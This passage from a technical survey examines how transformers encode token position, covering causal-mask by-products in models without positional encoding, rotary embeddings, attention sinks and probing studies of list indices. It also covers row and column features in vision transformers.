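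LayerNorm could be expected to erase a signal that consists of size. The signal survives because the residual stream also contains the token's own vector, and random weights amplify some coordinates of the attention output more than others. With Chi and colleagues' settings, the variance of one coordinate after LayerNorm is approximately

(i + 1 + 236c) / (i + 1 + 236),

where c is the amplification of that coordinate relative to the average. For c = 1.5, the variance is 1.50 at position 0, 1.25 at position 235 and 1.16 at position 511. A ReLU unit that reads this coordinate has a slightly higher average output early in the sequence. An untrained network might therefore acquire a faint linear signal after its first feed-forward layer.

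The variance account also explains why masked language models fail without positional encoding. Each token averages over the whole sequence, so all tokens have the same variance. Chi and colleagues found that in a trained model without positional encoding, variance still declined as predicted in the lowest layer, but higher layers departed from the prediction.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LEDiT*, found the effect in a transformer that generates images instead of predicting the next token. They added a causal mask and found that the variance in some layers falls approximately as 1/(i + 1). At twice the training resolution in each direction, the model with only the mask generated coherent but blurry objects. They attribute the blur to the variance no longer distinguishing late positions.

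### Similarity between neighbours

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different signal. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same earlier tokens, so their activations are similar. If attention is even and the values are independent, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, calculate a cosine similarity between positions i and j, with j the earlier one, of

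√((j + 1) / (i + 1)).

Position 9 thus has a similarity of 0.95 with position 8 and 0.71 with position 4. Position 999 has a similarity of 0.9995 with position 998 and 0.997 with position 994, so this signal also distinguishes nearby positions less clearly in long texts.

Attention scores also compare pairs of tokens, so a head could use this similarity to favour recent tokens without any direction that encodes position, but only after LayerNorm equalises the lengths of the outputs. Before LayerNorm, under the same assumptions, the expected dot product is the same for every earlier token, because earlier outputs are less similar in direction but longer, and the two effects cancel.

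Zuo and colleagues tested the idea on six-layer transformers with four tasks, including adding numbers and reversing a string of digits. For each token, they computed how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was the more similar one, which happens half the time by chance. In untrained networks, the share rose from about 0.5 in the input to between 0.97 and 0.99 after the first layer. Training lowered the share to between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last layer. Variance ordered the positions less reliably in the trained models, with shares between 0.43 and 0.85 in the last layer. A transformer without a causal mask showed no such pattern.

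Zuo and colleagues also trained four-layer ReLU probes to predict a token's position among 32 tokens. Each probe's input was either the activation, its variance, or its similarity to the activation at the last position. Similarity worked best in almost every layer. In untrained networks, the raw activations gave the worst results, so they conclude that these networks contain information about relative position but not absolute position.

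This conflicts with the result of Chi and colleagues, whose probe did recover absolute position from raw activations. The results may differ because Chi and colleagues drew new random vectors throughout, whereas Zuo and colleagues trained their probe on 1,600 sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4. A probe that must learn the size of a vector from a few tokens may not work on others. The sequences were also very short, so the high shares are weak evidence about texts of a thousand tokens.

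### A bias towards the beginning

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether the mask provides a general position signal. They prove that with more layers, the information at every token comes increasingly from the first token. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the third token takes a third of its information from each of the first three tokens after one layer. After two layers the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second token already contains information from the first. The proof leaves out residual connections, which preserve more of each token's own content.

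Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to read eight labelled items and a query, then give the label of the item that matched the query. In training, the matching item was always either first or last. Networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour both positions, while the network with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour only the first. They argue that a mask that simulated a positional encoding would have allowed it to learn both.

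This is good evidence that the mask doesn't supply a position code automatically. It is weaker evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, which needs a marked first token and a feed-forward layer between two attention layers. The network in the experiment had neither, since its items were random vectors and its attention layers followed each other directly, but a full language model has both.

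### What training adds to the by-product

The clearest support for the by-product explanation is that even an untrained network encodes position. Without training, the network cannot have learned to store position for use by attention or the output layer. The information comes from averaging over a growing number of tokens.

But the by-product is coarse at late positions, and in the first attention layer it consists of size and similarity, which a linear probe for position can't read. It also seems to take time during training to become something attention can use. In a comparison on 16 billion tokens, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* reports that a rotary model had a lower loss than an unencoded one throughout training. The paper attributes the gap to heads that attend to the current token or its neighbours, which develop more slowly without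 an encoding.

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing evidence of a linear code. The paper averages the activations at each position over 32,000 texts, much as Song and Zhong did for GPT-2, and treats each average as a position vector added to the content. If attention in the first layer were exactly even, these averages would be the same at every position. In trained models, heads attend more to some tokens than others, and the chance that one of those tokens has appeared grows with position, so the averages change quickly over the first few tokens and then level off.

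Dong and colleagues mainly studied TinyLlama, a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they trained on 50 billion more tokens without its positional encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly over all 2,048 positions. To find out where later tokens' position vectors come from, they removed either the position part or the content part from the values that attention copies from certain tokens. They repeated the test on a model trained from scratch, and measured perplexity each time.

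| Removed from the values | Converted model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 11.03 |
| Position part, first four tokens | over 1,000 | 263.53 |
| Position part, later tokens up to 256 | 13.36 | 20.91 |
| Content part, first four tokens | 8.20 | 11.66 |

The first few tokens evidently act as the marker on which later position vectors depend, as the BOS token does for the counting head. The removal probably did more than destroy position information. Even the GPT-2-sized model that could not use earlier tokens had a perplexity of only about 200, so a value over 1,000 suggests that the removal pushed the converted model into states it had never encountered in training.

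Attention uses these position vectors. When Dong and colleagues removed the position part from queries and keys in the converted model, the high scores for the first tokens dropped sharply, and scores no longer declined with distance. The attention-use explanation predicts this for a model that has to build its own position signal. They also passed the last layer's position vectors through the unembedding and got very similar next-token scores at every position within the training length. This suggests that the output layer makes little use of position, though the vectors share a large common part, which makes the scores look more alike than the differences between positions alone would.

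The position vectors also appear to form a smooth path. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, the converted model's perplexity on books rose from 11.92 to over 1,000. Dong and colleagues then stretched the path by interpolating between neighbouring position vectors in one early layer, and perplexity at that length fell to 15.58, so later layers must be able to use intermediate points on the path. A smooth path can still bend so much that no linear probe recovers the index. Linear probes on every layer, before and after training, would show how much of the linear structure comes from the architecture and how much from learning.

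## Language models with rotary position embeddings

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives attention the distance between two tokens directly. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and most recent open language models use it. Several studies find absolute position (a token's index in the sequence) inside rotary models. This is unexpected if models keep position in the residual stream because attention heads need to find it there, since a rotary model should then keep little of it.

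### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position i, it rotates each query pair by the angle iθ:

(q₁, q₂) → (q₁ cos iθ − q₂ sin iθ, q₁ sin iθ + q₂ cos iθ).

Rotary position embedding rotates pairs of coordinates in each token's query and key. For a token at position j, pair n, counted from 0, rotates by jθₙ, where θₙ = 10000^(−2n/d) and d is the length of the query. With d = 64, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 0.00013.

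The dot product of two points in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change the lengths. If the query pair starts at an angle φ ahead of the key pair, the two rotations change that angle to φ + iθ − jθ, so the pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

to the attention score. The positions i and j appear only as a difference, and adding up the pairs preserves this property. In matrix form, with R(i) for the rotation at position i,

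(R(i)q)ᵀ (R(j)k) = qᵀ R(j − i) k.

In 2021, EleutherAI derived the rotation from the requirement that attention scores depend only on the distance between tokens. It started with an encoding that multiplies the length of each coordinate pair at position i by r(i) and rotates the pair by an angle α(i). A token's score for itself contains r(i)², which must be the same at every position, so r is constant. Its score for the previous token contains α(i) − α(i − 1), which must also be constant, so the angle grows in equal steps. In the group's tests of models with 1.4 billion parameters, a rotary model reached a loss of 2.173, compared with 2.240 for a model with learned position vectors.

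An attention head with rotary embeddings can attend to the previous token without any position information in its input. If the head's query and key maps always produce a key that is one step of rotation ahead of the query, the score peaks at the previous token, just as it does for a head that reads a helix from the residual stream. Google's Gemma 7B, which uses rotary embeddings, builds position-based attention patterns from the pairs of dimensions that rotate fastest, according to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024).

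RoPE affects the residual stream only by changing the attention weights. It doesn't rotate the values or add anything directly to the stream.

### How absolute position can still arise

The rotation makes the attention scores independent of absolute position, but the attention weights still depend on it. The softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens the causal mask allows, and this sum has more terms later in the text. If a head gives the previous token a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0, the previous token's weight at position i is e² / (e² + i). This is 0.88 at position 1, 0.42 at position 10 and 0.07 at position 100. The head's output therefore depends on position, and later heads can build queries and keys from it.

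Averaging also leaves a trace, as it does in models without positional encoding. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the length of the first attention layer's output in trained Llama models (a rotary family from Meta), without a BOS token. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.87 at position 0, 0.73 at position 4, 0.63 at position 16 and 0.59 at position 64. It levels off because the values share a common direction. If each value has length 1 and a cosine of α with that direction, the expected squared length of the output is

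α² + (1 − α²) Σ p²,

where p stands for the attention weights. The sum is 1 for a token that attends only to itself and falls towards zero as attention spreads out, so the length falls towards α.

A prompt that repeats one token removes both sources of position, because averaging identical values gives the same result everywhere. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran such prompts without a BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed the very large activations that normally appear only at the first token. A rotary model can represent position only when the tokens differ.

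### Measuring absolute position in attention

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position adds to distance in explaining a head's attention. They sampled 4,000 token pairs per head and fitted two regressions. The baseline has a separate fitted value for every distance i − j, so it can match any pattern that depends on distance alone. The full model adds i and j as predictors. ΔR² is the share of variance the full model explains minus the share the baseline explains.

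Since the baseline already includes every distance, adding i and j introduces only one free parameter, the rate at which scores change as a pair moves along the text. Suppose queries at positions 2 and 3 have scores of 5 and 7 at distance 1, and 1 and 3 at distance 2. The baseline predicts the average at each distance, 6 and 2, and explains 80% of the variance. An increase of 2 per position explains the remaining 20%, so ΔR² is 0.2.

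The models were Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and the inputs were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

| Model | Attention heads | Highest ΔR² of any head | Median of the top 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 576 | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 0.241 | 0.047 |

The top thirty heads in each model all passed a significance test. But the average over all heads was only between 0.014 and 0.018 in Qwen, Mistral and the larger Llama-3.2-3B, so absolute position is a small correction for a typical head. Llama gave almost the same result on random tokens as on real text, which rules out the typical wording of article openings as the cause.

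The effect is strongest at the start of the text. For queries in the first five positions, ΔR² was 0.30 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.31 in Mistral. It fell to between 0.065 and 0.08 for positions 5 to 11, about 0.03 for positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 from position 200 onwards. This looks more like a signal that marks the start of the text than a count of position throughout it.

Ruscio and colleagues then changed the attention computation in the trained models, without retraining them, and measured the average ΔR² again.

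| Change | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0182 |
| No causal mask | 0.0051 (35%) | 0.0014 (9%) | 0.0022 (12%) |
| No rotation | 0.0413 (2.9 times) | 0.0496 (3.2 times) | 0.0391 (2.1 times) |
| Rotation speeds shuffled among the pairs | 0.0388 (2.7 times) | 0.0370 (2.4 times) | 0.0386 (2.1 times) |

They conclude that the mask produces most of the effect and that the rotations partly hide position information from the residual stream. Both results should be read with some caution. The size of the drop without the mask is uncertain because the paper also reports that 50% to 70% of ΔR² remained in every layer of Llama, so an average over all heads couldn't fall to 35%.

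The increase without rotation may be partly due to measuring shares of variance, because removing the rotation also removes variance that distance explained. In the example above, removing the difference between the two distances leaves scores of 3, 5, 3 and 5. The drift is unchanged but now explains all of the variance instead of a fifth.

### Scores or weights

Ruscio and colleagues explain the mask's contribution through the softmax denominator, a sum that grows with position. But they define ΔR² on the attention scores and describe their results as measurements of scores. The softmax is applied after the scores are computed, so its denominator affects only the weights.

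If the paper did measure scores, the drop without the mask must have another cause. Removing the mask lets every token attend to later ones, so the early layers' output no longer depends on how many tokens came before. The mask then affects the scores through the residual stream, so the paper's division into a mask part and a residual-stream part is not valid. All of ΔR² comes from the residual stream, since the rotation cannot supply absolute position.

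If they measured weights instead, the division makes more sense. The logarithm of a weight is the score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so even a head whose scores depend only on distance would have a positive ΔR². But in that case, part of the effect comes from normalising over more tokens and doesn't show that any head reads position.

Under either reading, absolute position in these models comes mainly from the mask, which favours the by-product explanation. One could distinguish the two readings by running the model with its mask, saving the scores, and computing ΔR² on both the scores and the weights.

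### What marks the first token

Because the first token can attend only to itself, its activation at every layer depends on that token alone. If it is a BOS token, the activation is the same for every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In the middle layers, the norm of this activation is about 14 times that of activations at other positions. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

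Qwen doesn't add a BOS token, so its first token varies with the text. In two heads of layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance in the main component of each head's output. These heads copy information about the first token's identity to later positions.

To test how much the first token contributes, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token's input vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. ΔR² for the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Replacing the activation at position 0 with an average from the middle of the text reduced ΔR² by 22% when done only in layer 11, but raised it by 28% when done in every layer. They attribute the increase to new variation between prompts at a position where the activation is normally constant.

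All of these tests ran without the causal mask, so the first token could attend to the whole text and its activation was no longer fixed. The 40% drop shows that the BOS token matters to the measured effect, but it doesn't cleanly test the role of the fixed activation.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argued in *What are you sinking?* that RoPE itself makes the first token special, because the rotation angle at position 0 is zero. This is hard to reconcile with the RoPE formula, since adding 100 to every position leaves all the scores unchanged. Kiya and colleagues tested the idea by rotating the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average fell from 92% to 91% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 82% to 79% in Qwen2-7B.

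They then forced the token at position 16, counting from 1, to attend only to itself, as the first token must. The share of heads that used it as a sink rose from almost zero to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. In most of these models, then, a token becomes a sink when it can't attend to other tokens, and the causal mask guarantees this for the first token.

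Ruscio and colleagues (2026) attribute the sink to the BOS token instead. In tests on Llama and Mistral, the sink moved with the BOS token to position 8 and largely disappeared when a random token replaced it. Peng and colleagues found this dependence only in Mistral, where removing the BOS token reduced the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it weakened the sink in the first two layers, but from the third layer on, 95% of heads had a sink with or without the token. Unlike Mistral, Llama can evidently mark the start of a text by structure alone, without a particular token.

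### Removing the direction that predicts position

If a rotary model encoded position along one direction, removing that direction should reduce the effect of position on attention. Ruscio and colleagues tried removing such a direction in Llama-3.2-1B and compared the effect with that of silencing attention heads.

| Intervention | Mean ΔR² | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0111 | – |
| Remove the direction that best predicts position | 0.0107 | 3% |
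| Silence the 52 heads that attend most to the first token | 0.0102 | 8% |
| Silence 52 random heads | 0.0092 | 17% |

They conclude that position is spread over many directions and heads. The last two rows can be compared fairly, and they show that the heads most focused on the first token aren't especially responsible. But the 3% and the 17% are not comparable, because one intervention removes a single dimension out of about two thousand at one layer, while the other removes the entire output of a tenth of the model's heads. If the silenced heads also count as zero in the average, silencing 52 of 512 would by itself lower the average by about 10%.

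The right control for removing one direction is to remove a random direction at the same layer. That would probably change almost nothing, in which case 3% could be a small but specific effect.

How small the 3% is depends on what ΔR² measures. The paper attributes 82% of the effect in this model to the softmax denominator, which no change to the residual stream can remove. If ΔR² measures attention weights, the direction would account for roughly a sixth of the remaining 18%. If it measures scores, the whole effect should be removable, and 3% is very little. Even then, the intervention doesn't affect heads before the chosen layer, and later layers may rebuild the signal. The direction that best predicts positions up to 255 also may not be the one that separates the first five, where most of the effect lies.

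A stronger intervention on rotary models had much larger effects. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimated a position vector for each of 128 positions in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of rotary models, by averaging middle-layer activations over sequences of random tokens. Wang then removed the two directions in which these vectors varied most, at the input to every layer and before the unembedding. To test copying, Wang had the model read 128 random tokens twice and measured how much its loss fell on the second reading. For GPT-2, Wang took the two directions from the table of learned position vectors.

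| Model | Loss of copying ability | Increase in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 2% | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 32% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88% | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68% | 9.3 |

Removing two random directions reduced copying ability by at most 3%. The rotary models were impaired more than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 has explicit position vectors. But guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the intervention damaged prediction in general and not just the use of position. The first token is a likely reason. If its average activation is many times longer than the others, as in Llama and Mistral, the direction of greatest variation points towards it, and removing that direction destroys the attention sink. The experiment shows that Pythia depends on the directions that distinguish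 positions, but it doesn't show that a gradual position code is responsible.

Dong and colleagues also tested a rotary version of TinyLlama. Removing the position part from the values at the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28, a much smaller increase than in the version without positional encoding. But removing only what distinguishes each position from the average over all positions raised perplexity above 1,000, so the test doesn't show that rotations make the model depend less on the first tokens.

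Attention uses the position part. When Dong and colleagues removed it from queries and keys but left the rotations in place, scores for the first tokens dropped sharply and scores declined less steeply with distance. They plot one head in the fifth layer and report similar results in many others. Some of the attention to nearby tokens in a rotary model therefore comes from the residual stream, not the rotation.

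### The index of an item in a list

Rotary embeddings give an attention head the distance to a token, but not which item in a list the token belongs to. A model that needs this index has to compute it and keep it in the residual stream. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra used linear probes to look for this index. Their prompts assigned 20 objects to 20 boxes and asked which box held a given object.

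The experiments used three models of 665 million parameters that differed only in how they handled attention and position. The first applied RoPE in every layer. The second did too, but alternate layers could attend only to the last 128 tokens. The third had the same short-range layers with RoPE, but its remaining layers, which could attend to the whole text, had no positional encoding.

The probes were logistic regressions on the 1,280-dimensional residual stream at layer 15, read at the tokens that name the boxes. They were trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on another 1,000. One probe predicted the item's place in the list, where chance was 5%, and another predicted the object that belonged to the box.

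| Model | Place in the list | Object in the box | Answers that followed place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| RoPE in every layer, half of them short-range | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| RoPE only in the short-range layers | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% |

Making half of the layers short-range lowered accuracy for the place in the list by about 3 points. Removing the encoding from the long-range layers lowered it by another 9 points but did not lower accuracy for the object. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the layers with positional information then attend to only a small part of the list, while the layers that attend to all of it must infer the order without that information. RoPE therefore improves the linear code for position, although it does not add that code to the activations itself.

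The probe has one output for each of the 20 places, so high accuracy shows that the places are linearly separable, but not that the index grows steadily along one direction. If every item takes about the same number of tokens, the probe may also be using token position, which then rises with the index.

For the last column of the table, Enouen and Galhotra copied the residual stream from one prompt into another and checked how the answer changed. An answer followed list position if, for example, the first prompt asked about its first item and the model then named the box of the second prompt's first item. Most answers followed the object instead (56.6% with RoPE everywhere and 68.6% in the third model), but the model with the least decodable index also used the index least.

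They repeated the test on 22 published models and 29 tasks. Of three ways of finding the answer, using position in the list was the most common in all 13 models that apply RoPE uniformly across layers, and in none of the 9 that vary it between layers or omit it from some. Among answers that fitted one of the three, it accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

This is better evidence for the attention-use explanation than any result on token position in rotary models, because the index serves a purpose that the rotation can't. Changing the index also changes which item the model retrieves.

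### The index of a word

A word's index can differ from its token position because one word may take several tokens. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda describes an afternoon's experiment with Wes Gurnee on GPT-2 small, which uses learned position vectors instead of rotary embeddings. They gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. They then used logistic regression to predict each word's index among the seven from the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token.

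Nanda didn't record the probe's accuracy but published the distribution of its guesses. Among words that ended at the same token position, the guesses were clearly weighted towards the correct word index, so the probe wasn't using token position alone. It distinguished the second word from the third well but did much worse on later words.

Nanda guesses that the mechanism is a head that attends strongly to a line break or full stop and weakly to every token that begins with a space, and copies only a "begins with a space" signal. If the attention scores before the softmax are 3 and 1, the share of attention on n one-token words is 2.72n / (20.09 + 2.72n). This share is 0.12 for one word and 0.21 for two, but 0.49 for seven and 0.52 for eight, so larger counts are harder to tell apart. Like the counting head in models without positional encoding, such a head needs a marker to count from.

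The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which Nanda points out. Word index and token position were correlated in the data, so the probe probably used both. A last token that begins with a space must be a one-token word, which gives a further clue to the index. Nanda and Gurnee also didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the directions the probe found.

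## Vision transformers with learned and with rotary position

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses pieces of an image as tokens. A typical model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches, and a linear map turns each of the 196 patches into a vector. The model adds a learned vector for each position, places an extra "class token" in front, and applies ordinary transformer layers without a causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other. A classifier then uses the final vector of the class token to assign the image to a category such as "coffee pot".

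These models score categories instead of next tokens. The log-odds formula applies to those scores, but they come from the class token, and a category doesn't reveal where any patch lies. The output-layer explanation therefore gives no direct reason for a patch's row or column to be encoded linearly. The by-product explanation also fails, because without a causal mask only a positional encoding can supply a patch's position.

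Image classification depends less on position than language does, because the patches show much of what is in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to five labelled images per category. Accuracy was 64.2% with learned position vectors and 61.4% without any position encoding.

### Separating position from image content

Neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike, so their activations can be similar even if the model has no information about position. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, compares the cosine similarity of each pair of patches' activations with how close the patches are on the grid. The rank correlation between the two (SSDC, for spatial similarity–distance correlation) is near 1 if nearer patches are consistently more similar, and near 0 if distance makes no difference. In untrained networks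 without positional encoding, SSDC was already between 0.57 and 0.64, mostly because of the images.

To remove this contribution, Mannes shuffles the patches across the grid while each cell keeps its position vector or rotation. Any SSDC that remains must come from position. In models trained without positional encoding, shuffling reduced SSDC almost to zero at every layer.

The same happened in models that had a positional encoding but received freshly shuffled patches throughout training. A patch's position gave no information about its neighbors in the image, and the models never learned the grid. Models evidently learn to represent position in the layout of the image only if position is informative about the image during training.

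In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to eight published models, four with learned position vectors and four with RoPE. They also trained linear probes on activations from shuffled images. One probe identifies a patch's exact position (chance is 0.5%), and others identify its row or column (chance is 7.1%).

The exact-position probe and SSDC can give very different results. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the learned position vectors among the grid positions in a model trained on category labels, the probe still scored 100%, but SSDC fell from 0.76 to 0.01. Each position still had a distinct vector, but neighbouring positions no longer had similar ones. The 196 vectors have 768 dimensions, so they can all be linearly independent, and a linear map can then assign them any numbers, including their row numbers. A successful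 linear probe for row number is therefore weak evidence that row number increases along a single direction.

### Row and column features in models with learned vectors

In models with learned vectors, the grid structure forms soon after the input. In the label-trained model, SSDC reaches 93% of its peak by layer 2, counting from 0. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations entering that layer. It approximates each patch's activation as a sum of 64 directions, or features, from a learned dictionary of 3,840.

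For each place on the grid, they selected the feature most specific to its row and the feature most specific to its column. Many places shared a feature, so they selected only 20 features in the label-trained model and 18 to 24 in the other three. In the label-trained model, nine of the ten row features each respond to a band of one or two adjacent rows. Nine of the ten column features do the same for columns, and together the bands tile the grid in order. These bands don't show that the model stores rows in discrete steps, because an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time would also cut a smooth curve into pieces.

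With the autoencoder's approximation and no features removed, exact-position accuracy was 99.7%. Zeroing the 20 features reduced it to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features gave 99.1%. Row and column information could be removed separately. Removing the row features lowered the share of variance in row number that a linear probe explained from 99% to 52% and hardly changed the column probe's share. Removing the column features lowered the column probe's share from 99% to 71% and did not affect the row probe's. Neither SSDC nor exact-position accuracy recovered in later layers.

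The selected features don't contain all the information about position. When Mannes and colleagues added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so that only the selected features were missing, exact-position accuracy rose to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model, while SSDC stayed between 0.07 and 0.25. The features therefore carry most of the position code's grid-like structure, but a probe can still find position in the reconstruction error.

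To test whether classification uses the features, Mannes and colleagues edited them at layer 2, adding the error back and leaving the pixels unchanged. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for the three models that have a classifier. The first was trained on a larger set of labelled images before ImageNet, the second with altered copies of the training images (AugReg), and the third with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also work well.

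| Edit to the positional features | Label-trained | AugReg | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Swap with the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swap with another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Zero the features | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Zero equally active random features | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

Moving the features between patches causes a drop 24 to 31 points larger than taking them from the same patch of another image. A wrong position also does more damage than no position. In one case, the edit changed the prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug.

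This is stronger evidence of use than most results for language models, because Mannes and colleagues chose the features only by where they respond, not by their effect on the output. The classifier reads the class token, so a patch's features can reach it only through attention. The edit doesn't show whether the features help set the attention weights or are copied along with the content.

### Position recomputed in attention

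*Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024) adapts RoPE to images, where each patch has two coordinates. In the larger models that Mannes and colleagues studied, each head has 32 rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. Half of the pairs rotate by an angle proportional to the patch's row, and the other half by an angle proportional to its column. Setting an angle to zero removes that rotation exactly, without changing the rest of the head.

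In all four rotary models, removing every rotation lowered SSDC at layer 4 to below 0.02 and reduced the accuracy of the row and column probes to about chance. In one of these models, removing only the row rotations lowered row probe accuracy from 65.5% to 7.8%, while column probe accuracy changed little, from 62.6% to 63.4%. Removing only the column rotations had the reverse effect. Removing a random half of the rotations lowered both probes to about 41%, so the separate effects on rows and columns are not just a result of removing half the signal.

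Mannes and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two rotary models and found no row or column bands. This is weak evidence that such features are absent, because the autoencoder's approximation alone raised SSDC by up to 0.21 in one of these models, about three times the change in models with learned vectors. The rotation tests are more reliable because they need no approximation.

Later layers can rebuild much of the missing structure. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in layers 0 to 5, restored them from layer 6, and measured SSDC on a scale where 0 means no rotations anywhere and 1 means the intact model. By layer 11, SSDC had returned to between 0.50 and 0.71. The comparison with learned vectors is not quite even, since rotary models receive a new position signal at every layer and models with learned vectors receive one only once. Even so, a good deal of position information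 could still be decoded from the models with learned vectors when the error was added back, and their later layers did not use it to restore the grid.

Rotary models differ in which layers' rotations produce the most structure. In one trained on category labels, rotations in the last six layers alone gave an SSDC of 0.71 on this scale, compared with 0.48 for the first six alone. In DINOv3, which Meta trained without labels, the last six gave 0.50 and the first six gave 0.85.

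The contrast is clearer in a model that has both encodings. Without the rotations, SSDC stayed close to normal through layer 6, then fell to 0.09 by layer 11, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. Without the learned vectors, SSDC was near zero until layer 3 but climbed to 0.42. The learned vectors therefore supply the early structure, and the rotations supply the late structure. Removing the rotations raised a probe's exact-position accuracy at layer 4 from 85.1% to 88.6%, but classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%, so position information that a probe can read does not replace the rotations.

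Classification also depends on rotations in the purely rotary models. Removing all the rotations lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 38.8% in one model, and the other two models with a classifier lost even more. But this removes both the distances that attention receives directly and any position information that builds up in the residual stream, so it doesn't show how much classification needs the information in the residual stream.

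Mannes and colleagues also looked for the heads that rebuild position information. Most of the important ones restore mainly rows or mainly columns. With early rotations off, disabling the rotations of the head that contributed most lowered accuracy by another 4.3 to 7.6 points, more than for any other head. Disabling the same head's rotations in the unmodified models lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so normal classification doesn't rely heavily on any one of these heads.

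### The image border as an anchor

A rotary model needs a fixed reference to work out an absolute row or column, because the rotations encode only relative offsets. The causal mask provides one in language models, and the image border seems to provide one in vision transformers. At layer 4, the row and column probes were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image but only 14% to 56% accurate for patches in the centre.

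A head that looks for the patch directly above illustrates how this could work. Suppose it gives that patch a score of 6 and the other 195 patches a score of 0. The patch above receives 67% of the attention. A patch in the top row has nothing above it, so the head spreads its attention evenly, at about 0.5% per patch. The head's output for the top row therefore differs from its output for other rows, and a head in the next layer can use that difference to recognise the second row. Each further step inward adds some error, which fits the steady decline in accuracy with distance from the edge.

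The class token is another possible reference, since it receives no rotation. DINOv3 also has four register tokens, which are not rotated either. When Mannes and colleagues stopped patches from attending to these tokens, accuracy at the edge remained between 72% and 91%. The tokens still matter, especially in DINOv3, where blocking attention to them removed four-fifths of the SSDC at layer 4.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, provide indirect evidence for the role of the border. They replaced the learned vectors of DINOv2, an earlier Meta model, with a form of ALiBi whose distances wrap around at the edges, so that border patches have as many near neighbours as the others. They then trained the modified model to reproduce the original's activations, after blanking the four channels most closely tied to position. Linear probes explained 86% of the variance in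 patch coordinates before the change and did worse than a constant guess afterwards. The same training with sinusoidal vectors restored the position signal, so blanking the channels doesn't alone explain the loss.

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, tested whether identical pixels produce the same activations at different positions. They cut two overlapping crops from each image and compared patches in the shared region. In DINOv3, the average cosine similarity was 0.93 when the crops were offset by one step and 0.66 at three steps. They attribute the drop to position, but the crops also differ outside the shared region, which can affect the shared patches through attention.

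### How training affects position in later layers

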